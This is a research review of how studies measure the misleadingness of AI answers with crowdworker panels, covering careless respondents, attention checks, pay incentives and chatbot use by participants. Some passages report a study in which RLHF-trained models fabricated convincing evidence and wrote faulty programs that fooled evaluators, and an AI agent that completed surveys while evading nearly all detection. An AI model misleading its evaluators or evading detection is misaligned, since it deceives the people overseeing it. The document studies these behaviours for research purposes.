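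Respondents who say yes to everything distort the results of some questions more than others. In 2020, a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but attempts to replicate it revealed serious problems with the data quality. If nobody drinks bleach but 5% of respondents say yes to everything, the estimate will be 5%. If a researcher asks "Does this drug prevent most strokes?" and the correct answer is no, people who always say yes count as misled whatever they read, but they count as correct if the question is "Do some patients still have strokes on this drug?"

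People may also misstate their traits. When a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University tried to recruit twins online, most of the pairs turned out not to be twins, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research*. Similarly, if a researcher pays for "adults with high blood pressure" and relies on their word, the panel could appear to match the target users but consist largely of people without the condition.

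### How careless answers change the two scores

Suppose researchers ask for the chance that a drug will cause a headache, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the truth is 0.10. Among attentive people, those who read a misleading answer estimate 0.30, and those who read a neutral answer estimate 0.10. The raw and controlled scores are then both 0.20.

Now suppose that 25% of each group are inattentive and pick a number between 0 and 1 at random. A tenth of them pick a number below the true value and miss by 0.05 on average, while the other nine tenths pick one above it and miss by 0.45 on average. Their average error is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41.

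| Group | Attentive people | Inattentive people | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.1025 | 0.2525 |
| Neutral answer | 0.75 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.1025 | 0.1025 |

The raw score has risen from 0.20 to about 0.25, while the controlled score has fallen to 0.15. In general, if a share *q* of each group is inattentive,

R = (1 − *q*) · R_att + *q* · *e*

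C = (1 − *q*) · C_att

R_att and C_att are the raw and controlled scores among attentive people, and *e* is the average error of inattentive people. Inattentive people's answers don't depend on what they read, so *e* is the same in both groups on average and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one raw score from the other.

Careless respondents pull the raw score towards *e*. They raised it in this example, but they would have lowered it if the answer had left attentive readers more than 0.41 from the truth. The size of *e* also depends on how careless respondents use the scale. Here, those who always choose the top would be off by 0.90, and those who leave a slider at the midpoint would be off by 0.40.

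Random answers shrink the controlled score towards zero, which can make two panels look different when their attentive members respond identically. Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Cuskley and Sulik estimate that about 40% of workers on unfiltered MTurk give unacceptable data. If all of those people answered at random, the same misleading answer would score 0.19 in a panel where they made up 5% and 0.12 in a panel where they made up 40%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the finding did not carry over from one panel to the other.

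Within one panel, carelessness that affects two answers equally shrinks the expected gap between them but doesn't change which one ranks higher. With *q* at 25%, the gap shrinks by a quarter, so a study needs about 78% more participants to have the same chance of detecting it, and more still because random answers add noise.

Carelessness can also raise the controlled score if it is more common among people who read the answer than in the neutral group. A long, dull answer may make more people stop reading than a single neutral sentence does. Suppose an answer has no effect on attentive people, who all believe 0.10, but 25% of its readers respond at random, compared with 15% in the neutral group. The raw scores are then 0.1025 and 0.0615, and the controlled score of 0.041 comes entirely from the difference in carelessness.

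### Attention checks and exclusion

Researchers use attention checks to find inattentive respondents. In one common type, they hide an instruction in a block of text, such as "ignore the question below and choose green", and count anyone who answers the question as inattentive. In other checks, they ask about something impossible, such as a meal at a restaurant that doesn't exist, to catch people who say yes to everything.

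Attentive people fail these checks too. Cuskley and Sulik cite failure rates of 14% to 18% for motivated or monitored participants in person, and up to 28% for unmotivated ones. Because each check covers only a moment of a study, Cuskley and Sulik exclude people only for failing more than one. Suppose attentive people fail each of three checks 10% of the time. Excluding anyone who fails a check would remove 27% of them, while requiring two failures would remove about 3%. Requiring two failures would still remove 84% of people who answer at random, if random answers have a one in four chance of passing each check.

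A check that comes after people read the answer can bias the comparison, because the answer may affect who passes. Suppose half of each group are experts, who end up 0.10 from the truth whatever they read, and half are novices, who end up 0.30 from it. Both groups then have a raw score of 0.20, and the controlled score is 0, as it should be, since the answer changed nobody's beliefs. But suppose the answer is so dense that 40% of the novices who read it lose patience and fail a later check, while nobody in the neutral group fails. Of every 100 people who read the answer, 50 experts and 30 novices remain, and their raw score is 0.175. The controlled score is now −0.025, so the answer seems to have improved people's beliefs, although it only caused some novices to be excluded.

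Excluding people for finishing too quickly carries the same risk. Li and Aral removed 19 of 4,946 participants for spending under three minutes on their survey. They found that highlighting uncertain statements made people spend less time on the search results, so a time limit could remove more of the people who saw the highlighting. Removing so few people can hardly have changed their findings, but a stricter limit could have.

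A check avoids this problem if it comes before either group has read the answer. In the nine-source comparison, two simple checks at the start raised an overall index of response validity from 0.771 to 0.822 without making the samples noticeably less representative. Researchers who have only later checks can report results both for everyone they assigned and after exclusions.

### Target users who skim

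Even well-placed checks may remove too many people, because target users don't always read carefully either. Cuskley and Sulik cite in-person studies in which about 25% of people failed on simple parts of a consent form and about 45% failed on more complex parts. If 40% of patients take in nothing from a chatbot's answer, the misleading answer about headaches would have a controlled score of 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 among patients, but 0.20 in a strictly screened panel. On this view, researchers should keep some inattentive crowdworkers so that the panel resembles the chatbot's users.

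But a patient who skims an answer about her own health is usually looking for something, and she may act on what she finds. She can also return to the answer later if she is worried. Suppose the chatbot writes, "The drug halves the risk of a stroke. In the trials, the rate fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." A patient who stops after the first sentence may be more misled than one who reads carefully. A crowdworker who reads neither sentence and drags the slider to a random point has not reported a belief. Keeping him in the analysis shrinks the controlled score, while including patients who skim could raise it. Researchers could better estimate the effect of skimming by showing attentive crowdworkers only the first sentence, or by giving them only a few seconds to read both.

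## Experiments that vary pay, stakes and time

Attentive crowdworkers still have to decide how much effort to put into judging an AI answer. Many studies pay a fixed fee, so workers earn the same whether they are right or wrong. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, including the people they later excluded, and the Oxford researchers who tested chatbots as medical assistants for the public also paid a flat fee. Workers have some reason to be careful because many researchers admit only people with high approval ratings. But researchers usually reject work for failed attention checks or implausible speed, which gives workers a reason to read the answer but not to find out whether it is true.

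### The cost and benefit of checking

Suppose a crowdworker thinks an AI answer has a 70% chance of being right, and that checking it would raise her own chance of being right to 90%. Checking takes a minute, which she values at 20 cents because she could spend it on another study. Under a flat fee, she earns nothing extra for checking. A 10-cent bonus for a correct answer adds only 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents on average, and the bonus would have to exceed $1 to make checking worthwhile. A patient who would pay $500 to avoid a mistake about her treatment gains 0.2 × $500 = $100 on average from the same check.

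Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this choice as a formula. In their version, the alternative to accepting the AI's answer is to solve the problem oneself. Slightly rearranged, it says that a person makes the effort only if

(P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) > λ

P_H is a person's chance of being right if she makes the effort, and P_AI is the AI's chance of being right. The reward for a correct answer is γ, the penalty for a wrong one is β, and the cost of the effort is λ. A fully informed and rational person will sometimes accept an answer she could have improved, because the expected gain from the effort can be smaller than λ. Under a flat fee, γ and β are both zero, so no effort is worthwhile.

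People act on their own estimates of these chances, which matters when an answer misleads without containing an error. A reader who believes she has understood "halves the risk" expects to gain nothing by checking it, so for her the left side of the formula is zero however large the bonus is.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when participants opened at least one of the sources linked in an answer, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question and got it right 60.1% of the time. When they opened none, they spent 1.08 minutes and got 49.2% right. At the study's average pay of $14.70 an hour, the extra minute was worth about 25 cents, so a bonus for each correct answer would have had to exceed roughly $2.30 to make up for the time spent opening sources. The true figure could be higher, since people who open sources may be more careful anyway. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source,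 as the formula predicts. But 45 did so every time they could, although they had no money to gain, so curiosity or conscientiousness must also motivate some participants.

### Experiments that vary the reward

In early work on how explanations, task difficulty and rewards affect overreliance, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with simulated AI advice and recorded how often participants accepted wrong predictions that came with explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes this work in a review of how people respond to AI errors.

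*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were recruited through Prolific for a base fee of £0.30. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

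In three of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned whether each participant had AI advice and whether they had money at stake. Those with stakes gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In Study 2, the researchers explained this rule once at the start. In Study 3 they repeated it with every question, and in Study 4 they also displayed the AI's advice automatically instead of on request.

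If a wrong answer counts as distance 1 and a correct or declined answer as 0, the raw score is the share of wrong answers among people with AI advice.

| Study | Stakes | Wrong answers without AI | Wrong answers with AI | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 55% | 89% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 10 cents | 46% | 81% | 0.35 |
| 3 | None | 40% | 87% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 10 cents | 32% | 76% | 0.44 |
| 4 | None | 38% | 92% | 0.54 |
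| 4 | 10 cents | 34% | 79% | 0.45 |

Stakes lowered the raw score by 8 to 13 points. The controlled score changed less, and hardly at all in Study 2, because people without AI also gave fewer wrong answers when money was at stake. But the result depends on how researchers score "I don't know". If they count it as distance 1, because the person has not reached the truth, stakes lower the controlled score from 0.18 to 0.16 in Study 2, from 0.17 to 0.11 in Study 3 and from 0.20 to 0.13 in Study 4. Researchers who pay for accuracy therefore need to choose this scoring rule in advance.

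Participants with stakes also asked for advice less often, 4.53 times out of six in Study 3 compared with 5.27 times without stakes, but they still relied on it far too much. Under the payment rule, answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above one half. People in Study 3 who had both AI and stakes were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, so they lost 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost only about half a cent. Even with stakes, most people remained convinced that the AI had given them the correct answer. In Study 2, people with AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, while only 17% of their answers were correct.

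A bonus can also fail because extra effort doesn't help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for accuracy among people who rated material with and without AI assistance. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that chance could explain. For both kinds of assistance, the bonus was associated with slightly but not significantly lower accuracy. The bonus did not significantly reduce overreliance, and it shrank the measured benefit of the assistance. Holstein and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Ho and others that performance pay improves crowdwork only on tasks where more effort produces better results.

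Holstein and colleagues themselves tested payment for independent effort. They gave 180 Prolific participants in the United States five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and could accept it or choose a label themselves. Everyone received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more, under one of three rules:

| Payment rule | Suggestions accepted | Images identified correctly |
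|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 3p for reaching it independently | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for reaching it independently when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's suggestion but barely changed their accuracy. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, using a weighted test. But the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small for an ordinary comparison between groups of 60 to distinguish from chance.

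Some participants also only appeared to decide independently. Under the second rule, participants chose to label an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% among those with no bonus. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it to get the bonus. A researcher who counted only accepted suggestions would have concluded that the bonus nearly eliminated overreliance.

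### Experiments that vary the cost of checking

Researchers can also make checking easier without changing the reward. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an explanation written by a language model.

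Both shorter aids saved time. People given the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those given the full article, although the full article may be better for complicated answers. People given the explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more of its errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. In terms of the formula, the explanations made checking faster but less likely to reveal the truth.

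Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their review of "organization-backed AI advisors", such as an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They conclude that links to sources make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. They point out that most studies record whether people relied on an answer but not whether they tried to check it. Without that record, a researcher can't tell whether a low misleadingness score came from careful checking or from general distrust of AI, and crowdworkers could differ from an airline's customers in either.

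When time is short, checking one answer also leaves less time for the next. Shaw and Nave (2026), as summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, secretly varied whether an AI was accurate. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and this pattern persisted with incentives and under time pressure.

### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best known study of misleading answers under a time limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The researchers suspected that this training could teach a model to seem right without being right. They compared the same models' answers before and after RLHF on questions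 about long passages and on programming problems.

The evaluators differed from a typical crowdworker panel. For the passages, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. During training, they removed people who were often wrong or agreed blindly with the model, leaving 35. For the programs, they hired 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering and kept 10.

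Passage evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the passage and the model's argument on screen. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Someone who used the full three minutes would earn $30 to $60 an hour, several times what Prolific recommends. Programming evaluators had ten minutes, could run their own tests, and earned between $1 and $9 per decision.

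RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted far more of their wrong answers. For passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes on passages both before and after and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence from the passages and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

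Wen and colleagues did not vary the pay or the time limit within a task, so their data can't show how much the result depends on either. The time limit alone can't explain the rise, because it was the same before and after RLHF, but the rise may not have happened without it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, and a fabricated quotation is much more convincing to someone who has no time to look for it in the passage. The $1.50 bonus gave the evaluators no extra time. It is reasonable to expect a similar result among people who glance at an answer, but less so among people who can spend an evening on it.

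A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the original account of how the models came to mislead. They inspected the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound right. When they restored the passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the choice of model or another of the changes must have contributed to it.

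*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that such cuts are common in practice, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulated people who lack the time to check a long article. The critics fixed only one of the three experimental settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The evaluators' mistakes are still good evidence that those particular answers misled people who had a few minutes to check them, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model more misleading.

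### Whether accuracy bonuses make panels more realistic

Researchers often add accuracy bonuses to give crowdworkers some of a patient's stake in being right. The film experiments suggest this works to some extent, since even 10 cents made people decline to answer more often and ask for less advice. A panel with no stakes may therefore overstate how many people a wrong answer would mislead in real use.

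But a bonus also encourages people to look answers up, perhaps with another chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's advice had consulted other sources. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the programming task so that evaluators could not paste the code into ChatGPT. Patients look things up too, but not necessarily as often. A real user with an everyday question might read one sentence of a search summary and move on, so a bonus could easily make a panel try harder than the target users and make the answer seem less misleading than it is.

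Bonuses can also change what people report without changing what they believe. In the programming task, an evaluator who claimed to be certain earned $9 if her decision was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Claiming 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and answering "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator who had no idea could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting she was unsure. Wen and colleagues warn that, because of these incentives, the confidence ratings are not true probabilities.

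Money also doesn't have the same effect as a real user's fear or hope. A bonus pays the same whichever answer is correct, so a crowdworker has no reason to want one answer to be true. A patient who hopes that a drug will save her may stop reading at "halves the risk" because that is what she wanted to hear. Fear might make her check every detail or avoid the details altogether. It is also unclear whether people examine answers on serious topics more closely, because Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-risk and low-risk topics within the same experiment.

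A real deadline also differs from the time limits in these studies. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could not return to a passage once their three minutes were up. A patient who has to decide about a drug by Friday can still ask her pharmacist on Thursday. A short limit is closer to the situation of a doctor who needs to know a dose immediately.

Reweighting can't correct for a payment rule that everyone in a panel shares, but researchers can randomly assign panel members different bonuses and report the score for each bonus size. If an answer's controlled score is 0.20 with no bonus and 0.19 with a $1 bonus, the stakes probably matter little within that range. If the score falls to 0.05 with the $1 bonus, the researchers need to know how hard the target users try, for instance from records of how often they open the sources that a chatbot cites.

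## Measurements of crowdworkers' own AI use

Some crowdworkers who look up answers use another chatbot to do so, although MTurk and Prolific both prohibit it, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Researchers use different methods to look for these AI-assisted respondents and for AI agent respondents, which complete a study in a person's place, so the evidence about each has different weaknesses.

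### How many crowdworkers get help from a chatbot

In an early study in 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model, as *A Penny for Your Prompts* recounts. A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, as reported in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before such tools existed and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. It attributed about a third of 161 new summaries to a model. The classifier had no information about copying and pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and only 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting more than a fluent style.

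Self-reports produce a similar number, but for the share of participants who use AI rather than the share of answers written with it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that about a quarter of participants did so sometimes and under 10% very frequently, and that the most common reason was wanting help expressing their thoughts. The 34% therefore includes many occasional users, so the share of answers written with AI is probably much lower.

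Some crowdworkers conceal their AI use. In a second Prolific study of 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 AI users from strong signs, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of them admitted it. The researchers' other measures had not flagged another 31 people who admitted using AI, so each measure misses some users.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. In one of their pilot studies on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers plainly came from a language model, but copying doesn't prove AI use, since people also copy unfamiliar words to look them up or move their own sentences around. Rilla and colleagues present the pilot as an illustration, not a finding, although elsewhere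 they refer to "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* used a stricter rule in a short survey about drones, run in July and August 2025. It flagged people who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, people who pasted text at least once per open-ended question, and people who said they had used AI. The rule caught 4 of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. With so few participants, the true share on Prolific could plausibly be between about 3% and 19%. Nobody on Prolific said they had used AI. On MTurk 39% did, but the researchers suspect that some of them were choosing options at random. The researchers could not independently confirm any individual case.

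The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who asked weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific to donate their chat histories and matched the chats to the studies those people had completed. AI assistance appeared in 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Yet 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, which is possible because they had taken part in so many studies that 1% comes to about 17 submissions per worker. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

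The 1% could be too low, because the chat histories would not show help from other companies' chatbots, and people who often broke the rules may have been less willing to donate their histories. It could also be too high, because the sample did not include people who rarely use ChatGPT, and they probably ask it for help less often.

### From writing tasks to estimates and choices

In most of these studies, participants had to write something, which takes effort and which chatbots do well. In a study of misleadingness, they often give a probability or choose between options. Moving a slider takes a second, so participants have little reason to consult a chatbot just to save time. They have more reason to if they want to be right, especially if the question is hard and a correct answer pays extra.

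Half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved bounded responses (answers from a limited range instead of free text), so closed questions can also be affected. Participants often used AI for only part of a task. For example, a participant could answer nine opinion questions unaided and ask ChatGPT only about the drug trial. The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies and is a poor guide to the rate in a study with difficult factual questions. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered experiment with about 4,000 planned participants, varies base pay and tracks AI use, so it could show how much pay affects that use.

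People who use AI for writing may still answer closed questions themselves, and answer them poorly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 67% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users probably chose an answer without asking a chatbot. A researcher who treats these people's estimates as AI output would misdiagnose the problem, because the estimates are more like those of inattentive respondents.

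### Two audits of AI agents

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that an autonomous AI agent can complete online surveys coherently while evading nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*. His result does not show how many such agents are in the panels. Two audits in 2026 tried to count them.

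| | *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5,200 respondents, 10 platforms | 7 platforms |
| Detection | Automated check of the software environment, plus six behavioural indicators | A series of tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents |
| Errors with known humans | None among 124 people | 2.4% of people tested in person |
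| Result | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere | 6–41% failed, depending on the platform |

The environment check in the first audit looks for signs such as automated scripts and AI-driven browser tools, according to Verasight (2026), a survey company whose panel took part. In a trial reported by Retraction Watch, the check correctly identified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But only five AI systems completed the 125 surveys, 25 each, so the trial shows little about how well the check would detect a different system.

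The responses that the first audit flagged also didn't resemble a modern agent's. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. If so, even the 11–16% on MTurk includes few AI agents of the kind that worries Westwood.

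The second audit's figures need a correction for people who fail by mistake. If 2.4% of humans fail and every agent does, a platform where 6% fail has (6 − 2.4) / 97.6 = 3.7% agents, and one where 41% fail has 39.5%. This assumes that people online fail as rarely as people who know a researcher is present. Careless crowdworkers may well fail more often, and if 6% of the humans on the best platform fail, it has no agents.

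Researchers have mistaken people for bots before, as with the MTurk workers whom Litman's team interviewed. A person who uses a chatbot to answer one question might fail a test meant for agents but would probably pass an environment check that looks for automation. This difference between the tests could explain some of the gap between the audits, as could the choice of platforms. Verasight quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, commenting on a second recent study (apparently this one), as saying that Prolific, Verasight and Connect have low but nonzero rates of apparent bots. Verasight has an obvious interest in repeating his comment.

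### The dispute over Prolific's role

Prolific funded the first audit and developed the detection tool it used. Two of the audit's authors work for Prolific, and a third used to advise the company. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the claims because Prolific has not made the tool available to outside researchers. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in the audit, called it rigorous.

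Prolific also uses the results to sell its services. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, its chief executive, Bradley (2026), cites the audit's estimate that a good respondent costs $8.26 on a direct panel, such as Prolific's, and $74.43 on a marketplace. Prolific promises customers twice the cost of any submission that its own bot check flags (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). The promise costs Prolific nothing when the check misses an agent, so it isn't evidence that the check misses few agents.

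Westwood's critics raise similar objections to his work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account that a platform monitors for months. They also complain that he withheld his code, so each side faults the other for not sharing its tools. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Two of the five critics have ties to Prolific, including Andrew Gordon, a Prolific researcher who led the audit. Gordon adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that Westwood never compared his agent's answers with those of real people. Their ties have not kept Gordon and Rothschild from publishing unflattering results, since both helped write the study that found AI in a third of Prolific summaries.

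Another group of researchers had suggested that bots were already present in one of their own Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that their statistical signs were insufficient evidence, but show on video that agents can perform three common types of online experiment. On balance, the evidence suggests that agents were rare on Prolific and Connect in early 2026, but this may change. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

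### What AI use does to the two scores

Suppose researchers return to the stroke drug and ask whether it saves about 1, 10 or 100 people per 1,000. The raw score is again the share of wrong choices. Without AI, 60% of participants choose wrongly after reading "halves the risk", and 30% do after reading a neutral answer. The invented figures below show what could happen when participants use AI.

| Respondent | Raw score, misleading answer | Raw score, neutral answer | Controlled score |
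|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Person whom a second model corrects | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Person to whom the same model repeats the answer | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Agent that knows the trial | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agent that relies on the text it was given | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The correcting model helps people in both groups, so what they read first no longer matters and their controlled score is 0. With the repeating model, people in the neutral group ask about the drug and get the misleading answer that the researcher was trying to keep from them. Nearly everyone has then seen that answer, so the controlled score is close to zero even if the answer does harm. The raw score is a better warning sign because it rises in both groups.

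An agent with good medical knowledge makes the answer look harmless, while one that draws its replies from the text on the page makes it look more harmful than it is for people. Agents built on the same model may also give nearly identical replies. A researcher who counts ten of them as ten independent people will report too small a margin of error.

The panel's score follows the same mixture formula as with inattentive respondents, with a term for each kind of respondent:

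C = (1 − *a* − *g*) · C_h + *a* · C_a + *g* · C_g

Here *a* is the share of AI-assisted people in the panel and *g* is the share of agents. C_h, C_a, and C_g are the controlled scores of people without AI, people with AI, and agents, respectively. If a second model corrects 10% of the panel and there are no agents, C = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.27. If the 10% are instead agents that rely on the text, C = 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35.

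The size of the problem depends heavily on which prevalence estimate applies. With a correcting model, the 1% estimated by Sehgal and colleagues would lower the score from 0.30 to 0.297, a difference too small for an ordinary study to detect. If the 34% who reported using AI all used it in this study, the score would be 0.20. At the 84% suspected on MTurk, it would be 0.05.

The formula assumes that people in both groups turn to AI equally often and that those who do would otherwise have answered like the rest of their group. Either assumption may be wrong. Readers may be more likely to consult a chatbot after an answer that makes them uneasy than after a bland one. Suppose 100 people read each answer, and "halves the risk" would have misled 60 of its readers, but 10 of those 60 feel unsure, ask a second chatbot and switch to the right choice. Nobody in the neutral group does this. The controlled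 score falls from 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 to 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. If a researcher detects the ten and excludes them, the score is 50/90 − 0.30, or about 0.26. This is still below 0.30 because the exclusions removed only people who would have been wrong.

### When target users consult AI too

If the researcher wants to know how far the answer misleads people who have no other information, the right number is 0.30. But if patients feel unsure as often as the crowdworkers did and ask a second chatbot in the same way, 0.20 is a better estimate of the harm, and the AI-assisted respondents belong in the panel.

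*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review that mostly treats AI use as a threat, ends by asking when AI help is part of how people normally respond. It concludes that researchers need to specify what they mean to study, such as a person alone or a person with a chatbot. For misleading AI answers, studying a person with a chatbot is often more realistic, because everyone who receives such an answer has access to one.

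Removing all AI use can make a panel less representative. If the controlled score is 0.30 without AI and a second model corrects 30% of patients, the patients' score is 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21. A panel in which the model corrects 10% of people scores 0.27, which is closer to the patients' score than the 0.30 from a panel without AI.

But a crowdworker's use of AI is not necessarily a good substitute for a patient's. Suppose a chatbot's answer includes the fact that a drug halves the risk of death, but not how many people per 1,000 it saves. If a researcher asks crowdworkers for that number, they can paste the question into a chatbot and get it. A patient who hasn't noticed that the number is missing might ask whether the drug is worth taking, and read again that it halves the risk. She is also likely to ask the same chatbot in the same conversation. So even if crowdworkers and patients consult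 AI equally often, crowdworkers may have more of their misunderstandings corrected.

Researchers could randomly assign some participants to see a second chatbot's reply to a question that patients really ask, and show the others only the first answer, rather than rely on whatever crowdworkers happen to do. If the controlled score is 0.30 with one answer and 0.15 with both, and 30% of patients seek a second reply, the estimate for patients is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.255. The panel can't supply the share of patients who seek a second reply, so researchers need another source for it. The argument doesn't extend to agents that pose as participants, because an agent's answers represent nobody in the target group unless target users also leave the reading to an agent.

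### Countermeasures and what they cost

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology. One hundred of them had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 of those reported seeing AI-generated responses. Of the 31 who had taken precautions, 21 had warned participants not to use AI and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

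The best evidence on whether such measures work comes from the second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which randomly assigned the 720 participants to one of nine versions of the summarising task. Some got a direct request not to use language models, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and some got neither. The researchers also showed some people the abstract as an image and disabled copying for others. A direct request combined with the image lowered estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The indirect request had no clear effect. Fewer chatbots could read images at the time, so the image would probably be less of an obstacle now.

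In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the number of suspected AI users on Prolific fell from 4 in 50 to none when participants were asked to promise not to use AI, but chance could explain the difference. When copy and paste was disabled on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The researchers advise against disabling copy and paste for now, although they think it may work better on other platforms. It also prevents researchers from using records of pasting as evidence of AI use.

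Requests not to use AI seem to deter some commercial agents from completing surveys. The same researchers tested three agents in February 2026, with several wordings of the instruction to complete the survey. The agents finished 38 of 90 attempts at the ordinary survey but only 7 of 90 when the survey included a request to promise not to use AI. In 61 of the 63 surveys they completed across all versions, the agents answered yes when asked whether AI had helped. These were unmodified products, and someone trying to deceive a platform might configure an agent to disclose less.

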